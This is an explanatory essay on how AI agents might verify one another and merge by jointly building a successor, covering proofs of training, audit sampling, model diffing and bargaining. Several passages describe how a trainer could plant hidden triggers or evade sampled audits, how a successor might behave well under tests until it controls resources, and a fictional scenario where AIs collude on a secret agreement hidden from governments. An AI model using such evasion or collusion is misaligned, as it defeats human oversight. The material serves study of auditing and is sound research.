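All the checks described so far start with an agent that already exists. The checking agent never saw where the other agent's weights, hardware and spare copies came from, and the owner may have prepared any of them for inspection. If the two agents instead build a successor together and both see everything that goes into it, neither has to search the finished machine for something the other hid. In 2008, Dai thought that checking a new AI while the parties build it would be much easier than finding out which code an existing AI runs. Election observers look into the empty ballot box before anyone votes for the same reason.

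Dai assumed that the parties would write the successor's goal into its code, so they could confirm that the machine runs the agreed code and read the goal from it. If the successor is a trained network, the parties can know exactly which weights the machine runs without knowing its goal. Building the successor together helps much more with confirming the weights than with identifying the goal.

### Rebuilding an agent in front of a witness

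Tim Freeman, who discussed these questions on the same mailing list as Dai, worked out how an agent could prove what code it runs without a trusted third party. Suppose the furniture maker's agent wants to convince the importer's agent that it runs a program *S*:

1. Both agents set up a manufacturing process that each can observe.
2. They use it to build a new machine, and both confirm that the machine runs *S*.
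3. The furniture maker's old agent gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down.

The importer's agent never finds out what the old agent was running, but this no longer matters if the old agent controls nothing. The handover is also evidence about the old agent's goals, since an agent is unlikely to give everything it has to a program that works against its goals. But if the old agent secretly kept half its fleet, *S* could be a front for it.

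In 2009, Dai pointed out that two agents could merge by the same process with one change. Both shut down and give their resources to a single new machine running a program they have agreed on. He called the technology "secure joint construction" and made clear that he was only assuming it exists. It was meant to replace courts, since the agents still have to bargain over the program but nobody has to enforce the bargain afterwards.

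Vladimir Slepnev asked for a model simple enough to program. In Dai's answer, each player submits the text of a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player can then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can submit a program that cooperates if both have transferred their resources to its machine and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 3. If the furniture maker's agent keeps its resources or submits a different program, the machine defects on the importer's behalf, and the furniture maker's agent gets at most 1.

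Dai conjectured that merging this way lets agents reach exactly the same agreements as reading each other's code does. Slepnev and another forum member worked out a proof for two players. As in Tennenholtz's result, an agreement can hold if it gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent determined to punish it.

Their proof also contains a fair lottery. Each agent picks a secret number from 0 to 99, and the program adds the two and keeps the last two digits. If the paperclip AI picks at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the thumbtack AI picks. The agents could use the result to decide whose goal prevails, with paperclips winning on any result below 60. The method fails if one agent sees the other's number before choosing. To prevent this, each could first publish a hash of its number combined with a long random string. The random string stops the other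 agent from finding the number by trying all hundred possibilities.

Building one successor together also avoids incompatible commitments, which could arise if each side deployed its own subagent bound to instructions that others can audit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes that option. Joint construction starts only after both sides agree on the terms, although an impatient agent could still build its own negotiator first.

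### If one side keeps its lorries

In a real merger, one agent may have to transfer first. A forum commenter compared this to two people on the phone who agree to hang up on the count of three. Dai's solution was to make it safe to go first by giving the successor a different goal for each case.

| Who has transferred | What the successor does |
|---|---|
| Both agents | Pursues the agreed compromise |
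| Only the importer's agent | Acts exactly as the importer's agent would have |
| Only the furniture maker's agent | Acts exactly as the furniture maker's agent would have |

If the furniture maker's agent holds back, the successor runs the importer's lorries as the importer's agent would have. The importer is no worse off, and the furniture maker gains nothing. This removes much of the danger of a merger, because the successor still works for the agent that went first.

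The safeguard is simplest when a transfer is all or nothing. An agent that hands over nine-tenths of its fleet and claims this is everything would be counted as having transferred. Suppose each side owns 100 lorries, and merging lets every lorry do 20% more work. If both are honest and share the work equally, each side gets the work of 120 ordinary lorries. If the furniture maker's agent hides ten, the successor has 190 lorries that do the work of 228. Each side gets half of that, or 114, and the ten hidden lorries bring the furniture maker's total to 124. The importer loses 6 by being deceived but still has more than the 100 it started with.

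Sharing the work in proportion to what each side contributes would remove this temptation. If the furniture maker hid lorries, it would get 90/190 of 228, or 108, and the hidden lorries would bring its total to 118, less than the 120 it gets by being honest. The successor would only have to count the lorries that arrive, which is easier than searching for hidden ones. But this rule wouldn't deter an agent that wanted to use its hidden lorries to block the successor's depots.

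To fall back on acting exactly as the importer's agent would have, the successor may need a complete copy of that agent, including its secrets, sealed until something goes wrong. The successor must also be able to tell that a transfer has happened and that nobody can reverse it. For example, the furniture maker's agent could sign over its depot, keep a spare key, and use it to burgle the depot a year later. Dai's safeguard covers a refusal to transfer, but not a theft after the transfer.

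### Which of the five facts still matter

Joint construction changes how much the checking agent needs to know about each of the five facts:

| Fact | After joint construction |
|---|---|
| Which model is running | Both sides saw the successor built, but need attestation to show that nobody has replaced it since |
| What the counterpart wants | Matters for the terms, and for what it might do with anything it kept |
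| What the successor will want | Becomes the main question |
| Whether the counterpart handed over everything | As hard to establish as before |
| Whether copies of the counterpart remain | As hard to establish as before |

The second row shows the biggest change. Suppose the successor maximises *s* × *U*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *U*₂, where *U*₂ is the goal that the furniture maker's agent reported. The importer's agent can read the whole formula and work out how late its flowers would arrive. If the delay is acceptable, it doesn't need to know whether *U*₂ is the other agent's real goal. The furniture maker's agent may have misreported its goal to get better terms, but it can't make the successor give flowers less weight than the formula does.

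A false *U*₂ becomes dangerous when the counterpart has kept something back, such as a copy of itself running on a rented server. An agent that is content with the compromise has less reason to do this than one whose real goal the successor ignores. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought copying might make agreements harder for AIs than for people. A person who breaks a promise has one body and will struggle to hide from the government, but a program can copy itself anywhere in the world. Watching the old agent shut down therefore doesn't show whether copies of it are still running.

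### Watching a network train

If the successor is a neural network, the parties can agree in advance on its starting weights, the training data and its order, and the program that adjusts the weights. These determine the finished weights, as long as the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time. The parties can therefore check, at least in principle, that the weights came from the agreed training process.

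The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving how a model was trained substantially harder than proving its replies, because training takes a long time, often involves chance, carries its state from one step to the next, and needs far more computation. Early work on cryptographic proofs of training measured which parts were most demanding to prove. A later system, Kaizen, combines the proofs of many small steps, which is essential for anything larger than a toy model. With another system, ZkAudit, a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and can then answer auditors' queries with further proofs. For instance, the importer's agent might ask how many training examples mention late flowers.

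Repeating only part of the run takes less compute. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer follows a public schedule that fixes the order of the data. The trainer saves the complete training state at regular intervals and, after training, publishes a hash that covers all the saved states. Auditors then pick some of the intervals, rerun the training from the saved state at the start of each, and check whether they reach the saved state at the end. The trainer can't alter the states to suit the auditors' choice because the hash is already public.

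According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rerunning parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust could check almost any property of the run, including the data, settings and network design. Individual chips could also save snapshots of the weights during training, which would make it harder to fake the training history later. The paper rates this logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Another test checks whether a partly trained model has memorised the examples it was supposedly just trained on.

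*Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a more hostile trainer, which controls the training script, data, memory and storage and wants to forge the record. A separate program beside the trainer, which also need not be trustworthy, helps produce a proof that anyone can check with little computation. The verifier relies on some simple hashing steps instead of the compute-intensive training. It needs the full starting state, and even a valid proof doesn't show whether the starting weights already contained a hidden trigger.

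### How much of the run to repeat

A small part of the data may be enough to corrupt a model. In AuditBench, 6,000 conversations could plant a hidden behaviour. Suppose the successor trains on 10 million examples, divided into 10,000 intervals of 1,000. A dishonest trainer could fit 6,000 false examples into six intervals. Auditors who replayed 300 random intervals would have only a 17% chance of picking at least one of the six.

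*If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about AI treaties, gives a rule for such samples. If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, the checker can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the work is bad. After 300 clean checks, the limit is 1%, or 100 intervals in this case. That may be good enough for a treaty that limits how much computing a country does, but here the auditors would have to replay about 36% of the run to have less than a 7.1% chance of missing all six bad intervals. They should also replay all of the last few intervals, because no later training would undo what the model learns there.

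Merging agents could do better, because they don't have to keep the successor secret from each other. Each could hold all the data, do the whole training run on its own machines, and compare its result with the other's. This would double the computing bill but expose any change that only one side made. If one run cost $100,000, the second would cost 5% of the $2 million the importer hopes to save.

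If the successor were trained twice, the parties also wouldn't have to agree on a chip. According to the same post, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only the concentration of impurities in its silicon, which ordinary optical inspection can't reveal. The post describes a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya in which each side uses its own chips and data passes between them only as light. Cankaya designed this for inference. Training is harder to audit this way because thousands of machines usually have to exchange results after every batch of data, so repeating any of it could tie up the whole data centre. The post suggests newer methods in which groups of machines train separately and synchronise only occasionally, so that auditors could repeat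 the work of one group.

All of this is much easier if both sides' machines produce exactly the same numbers, but different chips generally don't. A rounding difference in one training step changes the starting point of the next, so the two runs drift apart. The parties could train with whole-number arithmetic, or compare short intervals and accept results that nearly match. The second option lets a cheater make a small change in every interval without being detected.

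After training, the successor still has to run on somebody's hardware. To guard against tampering, one forum suggestion was a version of "I cut, you choose". If the agents built ten machines and the importer's agent picked nine to take apart, a single doctored machine would escape inspection one time in ten. This works only if taking a machine apart would reveal the tampering, and it might not if the tampering was done through impurities in the silicon.

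### What a verified recipe leaves unknown

A perfect record of training shows the parties what went into the successor and which weights came out. The teams that found the hidden objective in the 2025 contest had the weights and the training data, but they still had to investigate to work out what the objective was. Joint construction also gives the parties every intermediate version of the successor, so they can see when a habit first appeared.

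Either side could also try to bias the recipe. The furniture maker's agent might contribute 5,000 sample decisions that favour flowers half the time, as agreed. If the weather was fine in every example where flowers came first, the successor could learn to put flowers first only in fine weather. The importer's agent could approve each example individually and miss the pattern. With this many choices, the agent that understands training better has an advantage even though the process is open.

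Some of these tricks are easy to block. Training begins from random numbers, and an agent could privately try a thousand sets of them and propose the set that produced a successor favouring furniture. The parties can prevent this by drawing the numbers with the lottery described above. They can also refuse to start from either agent's weights. Training from scratch would avoid inheriting anyone's hidden trigger, but it costs much more than adapting an existing model.

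### When neither side knows

Suppose that neither agent cheats. They have a successor whose goal neither fully knows, rather like parents who have agreed on how to bring up a child. If there is a chance *q* that the successor turns out badly and costs each of them *L*, and each gains *g* otherwise, merging is worthwhile only if

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the possible loss is 100 times the gain, *q* has to be below about 1%. This is close to the earlier limit for an unreliable check, which was a miss rate of 7.1% when one counterpart in ten was a deceiver, so that a deceiver could get through in about 0.7% of all meetings. Losing its whole fleet is just as bad for an agent when the other side loses its fleet too.

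However, the requirement may be easier to meet when neither party knows more than the other. Both want to find any fault, so neither has a reason to withhold data or train the successor to pass the other's audit. If they don't like what they find, they can discard the successor and try again before transferring anything. A deceiver picks the lie that takes the most from its victim, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a training error to favour one side, and it may do only slight damage. The error could still be serious, for example if the successor learned to maximise parcels scanned instead of parcels delivered, which would serve both principals badly.

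Two honest builders can also produce a dishonest successor. If training gives the successor a goal of its own, it may recognise their tests and behave well until it controls the lorries. The builders then have the same problem as an agent inspecting a hostile counterpart, though they have better records to work from.

The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario from early 2026, in which Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, illustrates both kinds of ignorance. The two later work with a Chinese model to build another AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to give the Chinese model half of outer space and the other two a quarter each. Its designers are slightly unsure of its goals. Most governments know much less, because they think Consensus-1 merely enforces an arms-control treaty and can't understand its design well enough to find the secret agreement in it. Several of these governments are later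 overthrown.

Joint construction also takes a lot of time and computing power in the story. Consensus-1 has to run on new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months of the treaty, countries also have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Earlier in the story, Agent-4 and the Chinese model manage without a successor by spreading hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves through one company's systems, so that neither can seize control without the other. This works only while they need each other. The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and ran into problems, but was unsure whether the problems reflected something about reality or only a lack of imagination.

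### Would readable agents win?

A jointly built successor would be easier to specify if the builders could copy each agent's goal out of its network. In 2019, Ngo doubted that they could, because a goal may be encoded in the network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the builders wouldn't need to write it down if each agent could isolate the part of its network that judges outcomes. They could then train a successor to maximise a weighted average of the two parts' scores. But the successor might learn to exploit flaws in those parts, much as the model in the 2025 contest learned to please its graders.

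*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a later forum post, compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. It argues that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, the claim that they could merge their utility functions is not much better than the same claim about people. One commenter replied that such AIs could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values, but that this would be easiest for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, which the commenter called bad news.

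Dai also argued that competition would favour agents with separable goals. Even if most agents' goals are too entangled with the rest of their networks to extract, some other agents may be nearly as intelligent and have goals that a builder can extract. Those agents could gain by merging, so they would outcompete the rest.

Whether they would depends on how easily they can find one another. Suppose a separable goal makes an agent 10% less productive, and merging makes it 20% more productive, but only with a partner whose goal is also separable. If agents meet at random and a share *r* of them are separable, a separable agent does better than an entangled one when

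0.9 × (1 + 0.2*r*) > 1

which requires *r* to be above 56%. Below that, competition would eliminate the agents that Dai expected to win. If separable agents can seek each other out, each pair produces 8% more than two entangled agents, and they have the advantage from the start.

Matthew Barnett, reviewing Dai's argument for a newsletter, agreed that designers who can choose from a wide range of possible minds should find it easier to make cooperative ones. But he denied that cooperating must give an agent a competitive advantage. In evolution, an organism does better still if it gets the benefits of cooperation without cooperating itself, and he thought AIs could have the same incentive. He expected cooperation to improve gradually, in line with past trends.

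Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. Joint construction partly provides such a mechanism. A free rider could equip itself with a neat, removable goal unrelated to its real one and offer that to the builders. But if it then handed over all its lorries, it would have given them to a successor that pursues a goal it doesn't hold. The deception benefits the free rider only if it has kept some lorries back, or if the false goal happens to serve its real one.

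## Cheaper arrangements that need less checking

Agents that build a successor together still have to determine its objectives and whether either of them has kept something back. If they can't, they could still get part of a merger's gain by signing contracts about particular actions or handing over resources a little at a time. If both run on versions of the same model, they could also save effort by examining only what has changed in each version.

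### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Suppose the furniture maker's agent promises to lend the importer ten lorries every Friday. The importer's agent can check this by counting the lorries, without knowing the other agent's motives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a promise "ex post verifiable" if anyone who watches what happens can tell whether the parties kept it. A court or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce such a promise.

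Some of these promises help even when the parties can't agree on an outcome. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened between them. Each can announce a claim or send its navy, and each hopes to be the only one to send its navy, an outcome worth 5 to that country. No treaty can give both 5, because the most they can get in total is 7. But they can promise to write their choices on paper first and let the result determine what they do.

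| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs if they choose on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −5.5 each |

The improvements come from lotteries. If both countries write "navy", they share the seaway with a probability of 3/8 and fight otherwise. If only one does, it has a two-thirds chance of getting the whole seaway. That outcome is worth 8 to the country that gets the seaway and −1 to the other. The incentives are much the same as before, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect the countries to make the same choices. Neither country ends up worse off whatever they choose, which makes the change a safe Pareto improvement.

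This works without any insight into how either country makes decisions. An earlier scheme has each player send a representative with an altered utility function. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that the earlier scheme seems to require a lot of transparency about how the representative decides. The successor in a merger is such a representative.

Agents can also learn to make promises. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must carry out the proposals. Otherwise they all act freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. They stayed selfish and defected whenever there was no joint commitment. In a larger game with up to ten agents, they accepted joint proposals more than 99% of the time.

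In another game, any move that raises one agent's payoff by 2 lowers the other's by 1, so no single step benefits both. Agents that could commit several steps ahead learned to take turns, and each gained 1 every two rounds.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and mediators on six language models, each instructed to maximise its own points. The models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Without any arrangement, they achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. When they could vote on a contract that attached payments to particular actions, they achieved 80%. With a mediator that chose moves for the players who delegated to it, they achieved 70%.

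### Effort that nobody can see

In these experiments, the software saw every action and enforced every contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think almost any kind of outside enforcement requires promises that people can check afterwards, and many useful promises an agent could make can't be checked that way.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent plans routes for the importer's flowers. Careful planning costs $50 a load in computing and raises the chance that the flowers arrive fresh from 70% to 90%. If a fresh load is worth $1,000 more than a spoiled one, that $50 adds an average of $200 to the value of each load. But the importer's agent can't see how carefully the other agent plans, and any spoiled load could be due to bad luck.

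The contract could instead pay a bonus for each load that arrives fresh. Care raises the chance of earning it by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50/0.2, or $250. That may work if the agents can tell whether the flowers are fresh. If they can see only whether the lorry arrived on the right day, and care raises the chance of that by one percentage point, the bonus would have to be $5,000. The furniture maker could pay a fixed fee in return for the bonus, but its income would then depend mostly on luck.

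A long record makes effort easier to judge. If the contract required 80 fresh loads out of 100, a careful agent would fail less than 0.1% of the time and a careless one would pass less than 2% of the time. But an agent that skimped on a quarter of the loads would still pass about 94% of the time. Other kinds of effort, such as looking for a better route or warning the importer about a new competitor, leave no record.

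A contract on actions still requires the importer's agent to verify that the promised actions happened and that the counterpart has something to lose. A court can do little to penalize an agent that can move its money and return under another name.

### Handing over a little at a time

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, looked for exchanges that need no enforcement. They split an exchange into parts and ordered them so that, at every point, each agent gains more by continuing than by disappearing with what it has received. When the parts are independent, a fast algorithm can find such an order if one exists. The problem is much harder when the value of one part depends on another, as the value of a lorry might depend on having a depot nearby.

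In the trust game, the counterpart earned $25,000 by being honest and $150,000 by betraying Alice. Suppose Alice splits the deal into 20 equal steps. At each step she entrusts the counterpart with a twentieth of her savings and gets the money back, with her share of the profit, before the next step begins. The counterpart now earns $1,250 a step by being honest. If it betrays her, it gets $7,500, but only once, because Alice then stops.

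With *n* steps left, including the current one, the counterpart earns 1.25*n* by staying honest to the end. Betraying Alice earns it 7.5, so it gains more by betrayal when fewer than six steps remain. Alice never risks more than 5 at a time.

But both sides know which step is last. At that step, the counterpart gets 7.5 if it betrays Alice and 1.25 if it doesn't, so it will betray her. Alice can work this out and refuse to take the twentieth step. That makes the nineteenth step the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the eighteenth, and so on. If both follow this reasoning back to the beginning, Alice never takes the first step.

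A deposit would solve this. If the counterpart forfeited slightly more than 6.25 by betraying Alice, it would prefer honesty at every step, including the last. Without the split, the deposit would have to be more than 125.

The relationship could also be open-ended. If each step has a chance δ of being followed by another, the counterpart can expect to earn 1.25/(1 − δ) by staying honest. This is more than 7.5 if δ is above 5/6 (about 83%). Smaller steps wouldn't lower this threshold, because the honest earnings and the temptation shrink together. If an agent risks 100 times its gain, a betrayer takes 102 times what it would earn per step by staying honest, so the chance of continuing has to be above 99%.

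Tewolde and colleagues also tested open-ended games, with an 80% chance of another round. The models achieved 59% of the possible gain when they kept the same partner, but 32% when they had a new partner each round and a record of that partner's past behaviour. They achieved 23% when they also saw how earlier partners had behaved. Constant defection is still an equilibrium in all of these games, so an open-ended relationship makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

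Staged transfers work less well for a merger, because merging agents give up their resources for good, whereas Alice gets her money back after each step. If the counterpart instead kept everything Alice had handed over and could take it all at once, its gain from betraying her would grow by 7.5 a step while its remaining honest earnings shrank. From the fourth step on, it would gain more by betraying her than by staying honest. Lending lorries for a week at a time is therefore safer than transferring them one by one.

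The importer's agent would have to check that each loan came back. It would also need to know whether the counterpart had a private end date, for example because its principal planned to sell the fleet in June. The agent could learn little about the counterpart's objective from a record of honest steps, since a deceiver would also behave well while many steps remained.

### Comparing two versions of one model

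Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. If the importer and the furniture maker both fine-tuned the same open model, each agent could skip what the two models have in common and study what the other side changed. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such changes can be surprisingly easy to read. Their method has three steps:

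1. Give the original and the fine-tuned model the same random web text, and record their activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original's activations from those of the fine-tuned model, and average the differences over 10,000 texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which makes its writing resemble the material it trained on.

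One model had trained on false advice about baking cakes, and the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Another had trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The difference translated into "cat" and "kitty", although an auditor reading the training data would have seen only numbers.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an investigator running on GPT-5. With at most five questions, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models and got specific details right for 30%. An investigator with 50 questions but no clues identified the broad purpose for 39% and got specific details right for 1%.

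These traces seem to come from training on a single narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigators usually identified only the broad topic. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A counterpart with something to hide could therefore weaken the traces by adding ordinary web text to its training data, though this sometimes also weakened what the model was meant to learn.

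Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a newer method that compares the scores the two models give to every possible next token and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. It worked better than the 2025 method even when two-thirds of the data was unrelated. On a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing contest, a single pass found words, including "chocolate", related to at least a third of the model's 52 biases.

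The method needs only the models' output scores, so the furniture maker's agent could take part without sharing its weights. The importer's agent would then need proof that the scores came from the right model. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers another way to compare models with different designs, but it is only a first step and must be followed up with other methods.

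### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench's models are a harder test because they have been trained to conceal their hidden behaviours. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a forum post, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and breaks each table of differences into components. It then adds only the strongest component of each table back to the original model. This is meant to restore the hidden behaviour without the concealment, although the post describes this explanation as unverified.

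The resulting model answers 15 prompts that invite it to confess, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses from the replies. This method found 85–98% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents, but only 18–38% in models that had learned from conversations. The best result, a 2% miss rate, would meet the earlier 7.1% ceiling, but the worst, an 82% miss rate, would make the check useless.

The method also assumes there is one main thing to find. On the model with 52 biases, the strongest component revealed none of them, and the three strongest together revealed three. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a method based on output scores does about as well on AuditBench. The output-score method can also work without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

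*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that retrains part of a suspect model to distinguish it from an ordinary one. The researchers screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to be a fair test. The method worked on all seven. Even if the seven cases are independent, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 35%.

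A comparison can also find real differences but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Two methods missed this because the assumption rarely showed in replies to the 1,000 test prompts, and they reported side effects of the training instead. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, the investigators also found differences from the original model but not the secret behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) takes a more direct approach by attaching a small trained component that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. This approach is so far a proof of concept.

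### A small change can reverse a goal

Two agents might have nearly identical weights and still want very different things. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*. Adding a single component to that table changes the result from *Wh* to

*Wh* + *b*(*a* · *h*)

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers, and *a* · *h* measures how closely the activations match the pattern *a*. If they don't match at all, the layer behaves exactly as before. If they do, the layer adds *b*, which could change what the agent prefers. With the right *a*, this might happen only when the agent gains control of the importer's lorries.

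For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, *a* and *b* together contain 16,384 numbers, while the table contains 67 million. In the AuditBench model examined most closely in the SVD post, fine-tuning changed most tables mainly along one or two directions, and this was enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Some of the models Minder and colleagues studied had been trained on risky financial advice, which made them misbehave on other subjects too. The importer's agent therefore can't use the size of the change in its counterpart's weights to judge how far the counterpart's goal has moved.

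The importer's agent also needs a reference model it can trust for the comparison, because subtracting one model from another cancels whatever they share. If the furniture maker supplied an "original" that already contained the hidden objective, the difference would look harmless. The importer's agent should get the original from its publisher and check the fingerprint. It then has to trust the publisher, and even an honestly published model may have problems. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, didn't remove the quirks that their original model already had.

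A flaw that both agents inherited might favour neither of them. But if the publisher owned a rival haulage company, both agents could pass the comparison and then build a successor that served the rival.

A shared origin therefore makes one part of the check less work. Each agent still has to verify the reference model and examine everything about the other that has changed from it, including the other's prompt and memory. Before a merger, it also has to look for hidden resources and spare copies.

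### What only a full merger offers

Two AIs can sometimes get the whole gain of a merger by trading instead. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs, for example, could make their million each by swapping the paperclip AI's 50 tonnes of sheet metal for the other's 50 tonnes of wire. They could exchange a tonne at a time and weigh each delivery.

A merger is more useful when the agents can't list the useful actions in advance or can't see whether the other side performed them. For example, a successor that values fresh flowers doesn't need a bonus to plan carefully. When a road closes, it can reroute both delivery fleets at once without working out who owes whom. A merger also doesn't depend on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again.

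But if a cheaper arrangement is available, a merger has to be better than that arrangement. The 7.1% ceiling on the miss rate assumed that the alternative to merging was worth nothing. Suppose contracts already provide 80% of the gain. Merging then adds only the other 20%, while the possible loss is still 100 times the full gain. If nothing else changes, the ceiling becomes

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 100)

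or about 0.6%. If contracts provided more than about 88% of the gain, the merger wouldn't be worth the cost of the check, even if the check never missed a deceiver.

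## What would keep agents separate if checking were free

Suppose each agent could read the other's objectives perfectly at no cost, and could also see whether the other had kept back any lorries or copies of itself. Any deceptive agent would be caught, and no deal would fail because one side hid what it wanted, but four obstacles to a merger would remain.

### Many deals are efficient

Requiring a deal to be efficient, or Pareto optimal, rules out waste but little else. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a machine serving only the first of two parties is also Pareto optimal. The parties can rule out any deal that leaves one of them worse off than no deal, but that usually leaves a wide range of options.

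In the earlier example, merging the fleets saves $3 million, and the furniture maker's agent dislikes risk while the importer's agent doesn't mind it. Once both agents know this, Nash's rule gives the furniture maker a third of the savings, or $1 million. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most utility it could get. If the furniture maker's share is *x*, then √*x* = 1 − *x*, so it gets 38%, or about $1.15 million. An equal split of the money would give it $1.5 million. There are reasonable arguments for each rule, and checking the other agent's objectives doesn't show which one to use.

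Threats make the choice harder. Suppose neither agent minds risk, so Nash's rule splits the savings equally. If the furniture maker's agent can credibly threaten to cost the importer $1 million unless they merge, the rule gives the furniture maker $2 million, because the importer now has more to lose without a deal. One participant in the forum debates about merging thought the hardest part of bargaining was distinguishing it from extortion.

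Slepnev argued in 2019 that people would cooperate more if they didn't have to decide how to divide the benefits. His examples were children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and war. Dai, however, thought enforcement was usually the larger problem. Big companies lose a lot to shirking and infighting, and he saw no way to enforce a deal in which everyone agreed to stop.

Slepnev then wondered whether war belonged on his list, since two sides that both know who would win can settle without fighting. Dai replied with an example in which country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can still invade after losing the roll, which raises B's overall chance of being conquered to 99%.

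Building a successor together solves Dai's problem, because neither side has an army left to send, but it doesn't solve Slepnev's.

Even with perfect information, the parties might fail to agree because they have already bound themselves to incompatible demands, as Clifton warned. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) models how agents choose their commitments before the bargaining starts. If agents could read each other's commitments instantly, such failures would be rarer, but agents would also have a reason to commit quickly, because an agent that sees its counterpart already bound has to give way or lose everything. An agent might refuse to look at its counterpart's commitments, to show that they can't influence it.

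A reader of the post suggested commitments that destroy only part of the total when the two sides' demands add up to more than 100%. Each side demands 51% and destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side ends up with 47%, and only 6% of the total is lost.

Safe Pareto improvements, which helped the two countries in the seaway dispute, could also limit the damage. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents bargain as they would have anyway and turn to a simulated war, as Slepnev suggested, only if the talks fail. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies that leave neither side worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full, and gives conditions under which each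 agent would adopt them out of self-interest.

If the furniture maker's agent demanded half of the $3 million and the importer's agent demanded two-thirds, this would guarantee the furniture maker $1 million and the importer $1.5 million, so they would waste at most $500,000. The result depends on what the agents believe about counterparts that refuse to take part, and the proof assumes that the agents commit independently. They might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and then they would have to bargain again.

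The problem of choosing among efficient deals therefore mostly affects a merger's terms and how long the talks take. Even the least favourable of the three rules gives the furniture maker $1 million and the importer $1.5 million, so both have good reason to settle. The merger fails only if they bind themselves to incompatible demands without a fallback.

### When the agents make different predictions

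Two agents can also know each other's goals and still disagree about what will happen. Dai gave an example of this, among others, when he reported that two rational agents may find no rational successor they would both accept. An alien safe has a combination lock, and trying a combination costs $1. Each of two AIs values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because 0.9 × 3 is 2.7, which is more than 2.

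If the two AIs merged into a standard rational agent that averaged their beliefs, that agent would give each guess a probability of 45%. A guess would be worth only 0.45 × 3, or 1.35, so the merged agent would keep the money. Although at least one of the AIs must be wrong about the combination, each trusts its own guess and can foresee that the successor will pass up what that AI considers an excellent bet, so they refuse to merge.

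Critch worked out what a successor has to do to be Pareto optimal in such cases. At each step, it should choose the action that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. *E*₁ is how well the action would serve the first party's goal, according to its own beliefs. *P*₁ is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, given the successor's actions. *E*₂ and *P*₂ are the same for the second party. The successor therefore shifts weight toward the goal of whichever party has predicted better, and never averages the two sets of beliefs.

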